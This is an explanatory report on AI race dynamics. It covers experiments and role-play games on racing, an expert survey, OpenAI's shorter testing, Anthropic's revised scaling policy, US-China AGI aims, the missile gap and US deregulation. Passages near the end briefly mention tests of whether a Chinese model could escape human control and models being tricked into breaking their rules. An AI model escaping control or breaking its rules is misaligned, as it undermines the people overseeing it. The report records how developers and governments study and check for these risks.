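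The experiment's biggest limitation as evidence about laboratories or states is that every player had a rival. It varied the risk but not the competition, so it can't show how often people would have chosen Unsafe without a race. Players could also hurt only themselves, whereas the main worry about AI is that one developer's mistake would harm everyone. And a volunteer playing for £2 is a poor stand-in for a company with investors, lawyers and safety staff, let alone a government. The experiment does show that people will choose a faster and riskier option more than half the time when the rules reward it, and that a taste for gambling doesn't explain who does so.

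### Racing in role-playing games

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), players represented states as well as companies, though under much looser conditions. The paper describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the approach of AI powerful enough to transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Three of the researchers ran the sessions between September 2020 and July 2024.

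The players split into four teams, two representing the American and Chinese governments and two representing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. The teams divide their research effort among AI projects and choose up to two other actions, which can be almost anything, from a treaty to a cyberattack. A facilitator decides what happens, often with the help of dice.

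Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. Four sessions were for AI companies, seven for think tanks or charities, and many of the rest for students and trainees. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. In at least 39 sessions, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Most players came from Europe and North America, which matters because the roles included the Chinese government.

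Teams raced in almost every game. When teams published all their research, the companies almost always ended up in a race. In most games, governments also competed through companies, by funding or partnering with them, and in a large minority the two states competed directly. Company teams lectured governments about safety and then neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitators asked teams whether they wanted to delay releasing the most advanced AI, but no team ever delayed it because of an imminent safety concern. Some teams agreed to pause at an earlier stage, and those games often ended better.

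Players generally portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government. But in quite a few games, the losing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, which was worse than skipping precautions.

The game's rules explain much of this. Teams had victory conditions, which players usually try to meet, and working on safety took effort away from reaching the next technology. The designers deliberately set up the game so that companies would advance faster than governments unless the governments acted early. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected at the time in reality.

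The evidence also comes from just three facilitators, who acknowledge that they designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote up their own impressions. They had filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and for most patterns they give a rough frequency rather than a count. The players' refusal to delay is still striking, because they were free to do so and many knew the arguments for caution. But it is easier to take risks in a game, where nobody is harmed if the AI destroys the world.

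### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, run in late 2025, in which 272 experts answered the same questions over several rounds and saw each other's anonymous reasoning in between. One risk was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or "state-like actors" rush out AI for strategic or economic advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. It scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

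The experts put the chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6% (95% range 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at 7% if they took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something like democracy. The 16.6% is not a forecast of mass death, because a $100 billion loss would also count and is much less severe. The drop to 7% was one of the largest for any risk, which may mean that experts think racing is relatively easy to restrain, or simply that a high figure has further to fall.

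The study is good evidence that informed people are worried about racing, but it can't confirm that racing makes AI less safe, because the definition given to the experts already included that claim. The definition also does not separate companies from states. When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five chosen most often.

The three studies also share some contributors. Saeri helped write up the Intelligence Rising games, and Han is one of the Delphi study's many authors.

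### Shorter tests at OpenAI

Companies' behavior is harder to interpret than an experiment, but its consequences are real. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving testers only days to check new models for dangerous abilities. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary published the same day. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and found some of its worrying abilities only after two months. One person testing o3, a newer reasoning model, said the company had tested more thoroughly when the technology "was less important".

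The reported pressure came from commercial rivals. People familiar with the tests said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. TechBriefly also mentions DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published the same month, OpenAI gave a technical reason for quicker testing in general. It said that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up. It also said that experts were still carrying out deeper checks. The *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, adds that even the company's most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology, with or without safeguards.

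Both explanations could be true. A model that differs little from the last one needs less new testing, and software can run many tests faster than people can. But if a danger takes two months to find, a few days of testing will miss it unless the automated tools are far better than the old methods. People involved told the press that OpenAI spent less time testing, but the press accounts don't show that it released something dangerous as a result.

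### Promises that depend on rivals

The same OpenAI announcement said the company "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a "high-risk system without comparable safeguards". The news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

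The clause concerns other developers, whether American or Chinese, and mentions no state. Outsiders could see whether OpenAI had made the public announcement, but OpenAI would judge whether the other conditions were met. The clause only permits a change, so it doesn't show that OpenAI has relaxed anything. OpenAI still uses the policy, and wrote in 2026 that it "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks.

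Anthropic has changed its promises more substantially. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. The original text, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly" required Anthropic to pause training if its models outgrew its safety measures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

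In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", the same problem as in the game-theory models. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

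Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in *Anthropic drops safety pledge*, 2026).

Here a company clearly cited the fear of falling behind as a reason to weaken a safety promise. But Anthropic was preparing for a danger that, in its own words, "has not yet arisen", and it also gave other reasons when it announced the change. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had become dangerous, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. For example, its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time the studies finished. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. The think tank RAND had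 concluded that nobody could yet protect a model against the most capable state hackers.

The reason a company gives may not be the real one, because blaming competitors is a convenient way to explain a decision that is also profitable.

Observers disagree about how much the rewrite weakened Anthropic's policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. A commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied to the company's defenders that making an unconditional policy conditional is a "massive" change. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. The two views are compatible, because the rewrite kept Anthropic's current precautions but removed a limit on its future conduct. A promise to pause is most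 valuable when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it reached that point.

### When Anthropic would still wait

The new policy includes promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
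|---|---|
| It clearly leads, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor finds a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

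Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause in a close race against a careless rival, the most dangerous case in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Its policy resembles the strategy in Fernández Domingos and Han's computer model that starts with Safe and then copies the opponent. Two developers that follow such a rule can stay safe indefinitely, but one careless competitor may be enough to end that safety.

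Anthropic has also relaxed parts of its policy without mentioning competitors. In October 2024 it extended the maximum time between full assessments of a model from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had left staff too little time to improve the tests. In May 2025 it excluded more insiders from the threats its security standard had to protect against, arguing that the employees who could steal a model were too few to affect the risk much. Both explanations are plausible, but an outsider can't tell whether competition also played a part.

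### Releases that companies held back or restricted

Companies have sometimes accepted delay or inconvenience for safety. OpenAI, for example, allowed six months for testing GPT-4. It reportedly allowed a few days for o3, which is consistent with the idea that closer competition shortens testing, but two models are too few to establish this.

In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on some of its models without waiting for competitors to do the same. The most important were filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, with exemptions for trusted users. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards even when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. A company determined to go as fast as possible could have used that uncertainty to justify avoiding the cost. However, Anthropic describes the cost as reasonable and warns that the next level of safeguards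 may be much more expensive, so a company that adopted the current safeguards voluntarily may not adopt the next ones.

Precautions can also spread between competitors. Within a few months of Anthropic's first safety policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later added their own filters against biological weapons. Anthropic had hoped for this kind of "race to the top". This account comes from Anthropic itself, however, and its competitors may have acted partly for other reasons, such as public concern or the prospect of regulation.

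### Where foreign states come in

Anthropic's policy treats states mainly as potential thieves of AI models. It recommends that developers of the most powerful models protect those models even against attackers backed by "top-tier states". Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because of a collective action problem among AI developers, whatever their nationality.

Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, Firstpost reported. In announcing the rewrite, it also complained that governments had shifted toward "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth". That could well include competition with China, although the passage doesn't name it. Rivalry between states would then affect safety at a company indirectly, by making governments less willing to pass rules that bind all its competitors. Without such rules, a company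 that fears falling behind has to rely on its competitors' restraint. Anthropic says it wants these rules, and *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September 2026.

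## Are the United States and China racing for the same thing?

Both governments want to lead the world in AI, but they publicly define leadership differently. Americans often describe the contest as a race to reach AGI first. China's official plans focus mostly on using AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and there is no public sign that Beijing has organised a national effort to build AGI. But several Chinese companies do want to build it, and the government could change its plans. This matters for safety because a country's fear of losing depends on what it thinks its rival is trying to do, and it may be wrong.

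### The case that both are racing to AGI

The clearest American call for a race came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, a reference to the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the highest military priority, which would put the project ahead of other buyers of scarce supplies. It defined AGI as AI that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which many researchers would call superintelligence.

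All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but the vote covered 32 recommendations at once, including some on subjects unrelated to AGI, such as duty-free parcels. In their introduction, the commissioners listed AI among several industries, including batteries and robotics, in which China seeks "global dominance", but a state can seek to dominate the AI industry without trying to build AGI.

In the 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognise the importance of AGI and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake", a passage also quoted in *Against racing to AGI*. The essay's forecast is about what China will do once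 its leaders understand what AGI offers, so the absence of a Chinese AGI programme today doesn't refute it.

Some Chinese evidence points the same way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI. In 2017 the government set a goal for China to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and in 2018 Xi Jinping ordered the country to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", as translated in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. AI also has a much larger place in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. One of the 52 concerns general AI.

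### Half a sentence about general AI

The phrase appears in a passage on models and algorithms. In Euclera's English translation, the planners promise to encourage work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

Readers disagree about how much this means. The writer Johanna Costigan, in the DigiChina collection, notes that the Chinese term translates as "general-purpose" AI, which suggests a tool with many uses more than a humanlike mind. The government also left the term out of its 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, so Costigan reads AGI as a long-term interest. One commenter in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, makes the same point about translation and adds that Chinese AI plans have used the term since 2017. Another replies that the 2017 document was not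 a five-year plan, and that the priorities in five-year plans usually affect who gets promoted. If so, even half a sentence in the plan could persuade some officials to fund AGI projects.

The rest of the plan suggests that general AI is a fairly low priority. The planners promise "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs" for chips, machine tools and several other technologies, but only feasibility studies for the ultra-large computing clusters that a serious attempt at AGI would probably need. Costigan calls the phrase about general AI the closest the plan comes to mentioning AGI, but a list of brain-science projects also includes the aim to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", with no date or budget.

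### A plan to spread AI

The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, set out a much more detailed programme in its "AI+" Initiative of August 2025. It wants AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It aims for more than 70% adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The 2030 target covers only these devices and agents, although *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes it as integrating AI across 90% of the economy. The initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

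Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Communist Party has long thought about AI "in a very instrumental way", asking what it can do for the party's goals over the next five years. Those goals are pressing, as China's population has fallen for four years in a row and VandeHei puts youth unemployment at 19%. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which became valuable through widespread use.

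Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, went further, telling a House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Chan thinks China's AI industry is mostly competing to make models cheaper to run, to get more people to use them, and to put AI into cars, robots and other physical products.

The comparison with electricity can mislead, though. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, argues that Beijing sees AI as "unlike any other general-purpose technology". It is also unclear whether the strategy has put China ahead in adoption, since CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that surveys contradict each other. The same State Council initiative that promotes the spread of AI also asks for frontier work, including new model architectures and breakthroughs in ultra-large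 computing clusters, both of which would help anyone building AGI.

### Compute and money

An all-out attempt at AGI would probably require the state to take the best chips from many users and give them to one or two projects. Transformer found no concerted move to do this. The Five-Year Plan calls for "nationwide integrated monitoring and scheduling of computing power", but Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina collection that the purpose is to reduce waste. Local governments had built data centres with little regard for demand, and the national network would send work to those with spare capacity, spreading scarce chips among many users. The same system might help a future government to commandeer the chips, so a decision to reserve a very large cluster for one developer would be an important warning sign.

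Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chan reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, which averages about nine times Alibaba's annual figure per company. When Transformer compared Zhipu with OpenAI, Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while OpenAI had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone.

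Chinese companies' low spending is good evidence that they can't race on compute as American ones do, but much weaker evidence that they don't want to. Chan attributes the spending gap partly to American export controls and a shortage of capital. The government's funding choices are better evidence of intent. Chan describes China's effort to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like", and a new $138 billion national venture capital fund has robots and other "embodied" AI as a key target. The Chinese state can mobilise for a technology when it wants to, and so far it has chosen chips and robots.

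Even this evidence is ambiguous. A government that wanted AGI in ten years would also start with chips. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, believe that true AGI must have a body and interact with the physical world. If they are right, some of the funding for robots also supports the development of AGI.

The evidence against a Chinese crash programme is therefore much better than the evidence against Chinese interest in AGI. But it rests on public documents, and its main interpreters are not fully independent of one another. The Transformer article draws on both Chan and Sheehan, and on research its author co-wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and leading critic of the race claim. A secret programme would not appear in the public plans, although one as large as the American build-out would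 need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be hard to hide.

### What Washington wants

The American government has not focused consistently on AGI either. Under President Biden, fear that China would reach it first helped motivate the export controls on chips. Under President Trump, according to Transformer, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Rendall and colleagues point out that the administration also let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it saw itself as racing China to superintelligence.

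Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that the race to AGI that clearly exists is between American companies. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought current methods probably wouldn't reach it.

Sacks's definition of winning is close to what Beijing seems to want. Osaji (2026) argues in *China Is Running a Different AI Race* that China wants people around the world to depend on its AI, and so is making it cheap, easy to export and "open-weight", meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model. Chorzempa also sees "striking similarities" between the two governments' plans, which both treat AI as a strategic contest and call for faster development and adoption. On this evidence, the two governments' clearest shared goal is to gain foreign users.

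A contest for users has different dangers from a race to AGI. Market share shifts gradually and a country can win it back, so neither side has to fear that the other will gain a decisive strategic advantage. But developers competing for users have a reason to release capable models cheaply and openly, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### What changed in late 2026

American thinking has moved back toward superintelligence. In September 2026 VandeHei summed it up as a belief that the first nation to reach superintelligence "wins everything". VandeHei also wrote that China's leaders worry little about rogue AI and mostly fear that people will use AI against the regime. That month China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, publicly warned that AI-driven "cognitive warfare" could threaten the country's political security.

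That account of Chinese attitudes was already becoming too simple. In a December Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Beijing explicitly added loss of control to the dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released in September. A year earlier, in the AI+ Initiative, the State Council had named more ordinary problems, such as models that make things up or treat groups unfairly. Thorbecke also lists recent steps by five leading companies.

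| Company | Model | Reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Hy4 | Published an 81-page report that included outside tests for severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Commissioned an outside assessment of whether the model could escape human control |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Reduced the model's cyber capabilities |
| Zhipu | GLM 5.3 | Reviewed security before releasing the model's weights in stages |
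| Alibaba | Latest flagship | Added safeguards and kept a more powerful version closed |

These companies had published few safety reports to begin with. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report for only 3.6%, or about 31. A model with published test results may still be unsafe. Chan told Congress in April that American government testers and others had found Chinese models weaker than American ones at basic tasks such as resisting attempts to trick them into breaking their rules.

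China has been slow to adopt binding rules on AI. Officials recently announced plans for legislation covering AI's full life cycle, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that the State Council had been working on an AI law since mid-2023. Thorbecke thinks the Communist Party's own interests may matter more than any foreign pressure, because a party so concerned with control has little reason to tolerate machines it can't control.

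The new caution also suggests ambition, since a company that pays to test whether its model can escape human control presumably expects to build models that might. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has called for international cooperation on recursive self-improvement, the loop of AI building better AI, which could produce a decisive lead. Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed, acting more like an American developer than a company trying to spread AI as widely as possible. Leading Chinese developers are therefore starting to resemble their American competitors in both ambition and caution, but there is no sign that the Chinese state has made AGI a national target.

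### How a mistaken belief could create a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the race between the United States and China for a decisive advantage as a "dangerous fiction", and considers it dangerous partly because it might come true. The argument has five steps.

1. American officials conclude that China is racing to AGI.
2. They respond with more spending, export controls and public talk of dominance.
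3. Chinese officials see the response and can't tell whether fear or ambition lies behind it. Either way, they conclude that the United States expects AGI to bring great power and may use that power against China.
4. They start the crash programme that they had not previously planned.
5. American officials discover the programme and take it as proof that they were right from the beginning.

The last step makes the original mistake very hard to detect, because by then the evidence supports it. The argument doesn't require bad faith, and it applies equally if China makes the first mistake.

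Something like this has already happened with chips. Chan says that American controls shocked China's party-state and led policymakers to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority. But the controls sped up an existing effort. In 2014, China had set out to become a global leader in every major part of the chip industry by 2030.

With AGI, the fourth step hasn't happened, at least in public. Chinese developers have responded to the chip shortage mainly by using the chips they have more efficiently. A government that expects to lose a contest over compute may prefer to compete on something else, so American alarm is far from certain to lead to a Chinese crash programme. Rendall and colleagues still think China could feel compelled to race if the American story becomes widely accepted.

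Talk of a race may be making agreement harder. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's comment, but American rhetoric could plausibly weaken the Chinese officials and researchers whom an American government would most want to succeed.

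### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is a good test of the argument, because historians now know what both sides had. After Sputnik, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have a commanding lead in intercontinental missiles. In early 1960 the main American intelligence estimate still projected well over 100 Soviet missiles by mid-1961. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

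The Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles in 1961, a tenth of the American total. Its first model was so large and so slow to prepare for launch that Khrushchev chose to build very few and wait for a better one. By September 1961, photographs from new American spy satellites had largely settled the question of how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

Kennedy sped up the American missile programmes within months of taking office. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles on land and 656 shorter-range missiles on submarines. That year the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in a speech that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union built up its own forces during the 1960s, and by 1972 it had roughly 1,500 intercontinental missiles on land. It then held the lead in land-based missiles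 that Americans had feared in the 1950s, about a decade later than they had expected.

This fits the five steps quite well, but the mistake enlarged a race that already existed. The United States had begun work on its first intercontinental missiles before Sputnik, and the Soviet Union would have eventually wanted a large force whatever the Americans did. If Americans are wrong about China and AGI, they are probably making the same kind of mistake. China is competing in AI, but they would be wrong about its goal and speed.

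Correcting the mistake also did little to slow the buildup. By the autumn of 1961 Kennedy's officials knew that the United States was ahead, yet most of the 1,054 missiles were deployed after that. The Air Force wanted even more, and building fewer would have been awkward for Kennedy because he had campaigned on the gap. Better information about China might likewise do little to slow American AI development, since the companies have commercial reasons to continue.

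Information about AI will also be harder to get. Satellites could count Soviet missiles because the launch sites were large and had only one purpose. Satellites can find data centres too, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether its computers are training an AGI or running a shopping app.

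## Has rivalry with China weakened government safety rules?

Fear of losing to China has helped weaken American AI safety rules, but seldom by itself. In the clearest case, President Trump called off the signing of an AI safety order in May 2026 because, he said, it might endanger the country's lead. Twelve days later, he signed a version with a shorter review period. Companies and investors had their own reasons to oppose that order and most earlier rules, so it is hard to tell how much the rivalry contributed. Security fears have also led the same administration to review AI models before release and to force one company to withdraw two models.

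### The campaign against California's bill

Technology companies cited competition with China to oppose regulation well before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* dates the practice to the mid-2010s. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

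In 2024 opponents of a California bill, SB 1047, applied the argument to frontier AI. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause a catastrophe and be able to shut them down. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

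The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He didn't mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out models based on their cost and computing power, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The risk of losing them gave him reason to listen to the industry, whatever it said about China. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The China argument may have contributed to the veto, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

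### The repeal of Biden's order

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to tell the government when they were training one and to share their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks of the White House said R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order, because it had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

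Sacks was defending a decision that Trump had already made for other reasons. In their July 2024 platform, the Republicans promised to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". R1 can't have caused the repeal, but it prompted new calls for deregulation and probably made it harder to argue for a replacement.

### The Action Plan and the states

The White House then asked for advice on a national AI plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and ties it to every proposal, including faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright rules for training data. Because OpenAI used the same argument for so many unrelated requests, competition with China is unlikely to have been the real reason for all of them.

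The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging states from regulating AI, and buying more AI for the government, especially for the Defense Department. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* summarises the three executive orders Trump issued with the plan. One sped up data-centre construction and another promoted American AI exports. The third required federal agencies to buy only language models that put accuracy and ideological neutrality first, a rule that had more to do with American politics than with China. The plan still kept some safety work by asking government testers to check frontier models for national-security risks.

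Supporters of deregulation had less success in Congress. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and its proponents warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The China argument evidently did not outweigh the states' wish to make their own laws.

The industry kept arguing that regulation would help China. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the AI race in 2025, and its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". That August, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. One of its aims is to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

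### An order postponed for twelve days

In April 2026 the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting and warned them about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Officials then drafted an executive order under which AI companies would voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release.

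Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on 21 May but cancelled the event hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was "leading China" and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to the Associated Press report *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026). Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) and Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) give the same reason, so his stated reason is well established. He did not say which part of the order would help China.

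There are other explanations for the postponement. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people who said that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. A consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* blames resistance from the industry, including from Sacks, who had by then left his White House post. Reuters reports that industry advocates feared for profits if the order slowed releases or made companies change their models. These explanations are compatible with Trump's, because someone who wanted to protect profits would have good reason to talk about China to a president who cares about winning.

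Trump signed the order on 2 June, without a ceremony. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, senior aides had persuaded him that the administration couldn't put off a framework forever, and had changed little of substance except the review period, which they cut from 90 days to 30. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

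The cut in review time from 90 days to 30 is the most concrete effect traceable to the China argument and the lobbying together. It could matter a good deal, because testers found some of GPT-4's worrying abilities only after two months. The shorter review might miss a danger that the longer one would catch.

### Who spread the race claim

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, describes how the technology industry used the claim of a race with China to get what it wanted from government. Much of the evidence also appears in the Transformer article, which one of the four wrote. The paper identifies two groups that made the claim for different purposes.

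The first group, which was influential under Biden, included the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the think tanks RAND and CSET, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Many of its members believed that AGI might arrive soon and give its owner lasting dominance, and they wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The second group, which has close ties to the Trump administration, includes Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Peter Thiel and the data company Scale AI. It has mostly wanted lighter regulation and more government contracts. The same claim about China has therefore supported both tighter and looser government control of technology.

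Some of the people making the claim stood to gain from it. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was just a sales pitch. Scale AI, whose founder warned Congress about Chinese military AI, won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in an essay for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, soon started a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. The fund reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

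In an earlier paper quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In an excerpt from the same critique in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that the story serves to justify policies that favour AI companies over the rest of society.

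The evidence shows who made the claim and who profited. It is weaker on whether companies influenced officials, because an official who repeats a company's argument may have believed it already. The research is also not entirely independent of its subject, since Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for work at RAND and CSET. If anything, that connection would give Transformer a reason to go easy on the first group.

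### Reasons to believe it

Many people who talked about a race were sincere. Biden's senior officials told Axios reporters in background conversations that every move aimed to keep China from winning in AI, whatever they said in public about ethics or jobs. They had little reason to invent this, because it was less flattering than their public statements. Transformer accepts that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

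They also had evidence that the competition was real. China had announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI, and DeepSeek's R1 showed how quickly a Chinese company could catch up. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) reports that at an April 2026 House hearing on Chinese theft of American AI, the committee's chairman called chip smuggling a "pervasive threat". Some critics accept part of the case. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin disputes the idea that the first country to reach AGI wins permanently, but agrees that the competition and its risks are real.

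The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues against AI treaties on the grounds that American companies would mostly obey the rules, because courts would enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. The institute compares this to Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet behaviour under Cold War arms control. It adds that because China is behind in AI models and hardware, it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tries to speed up.

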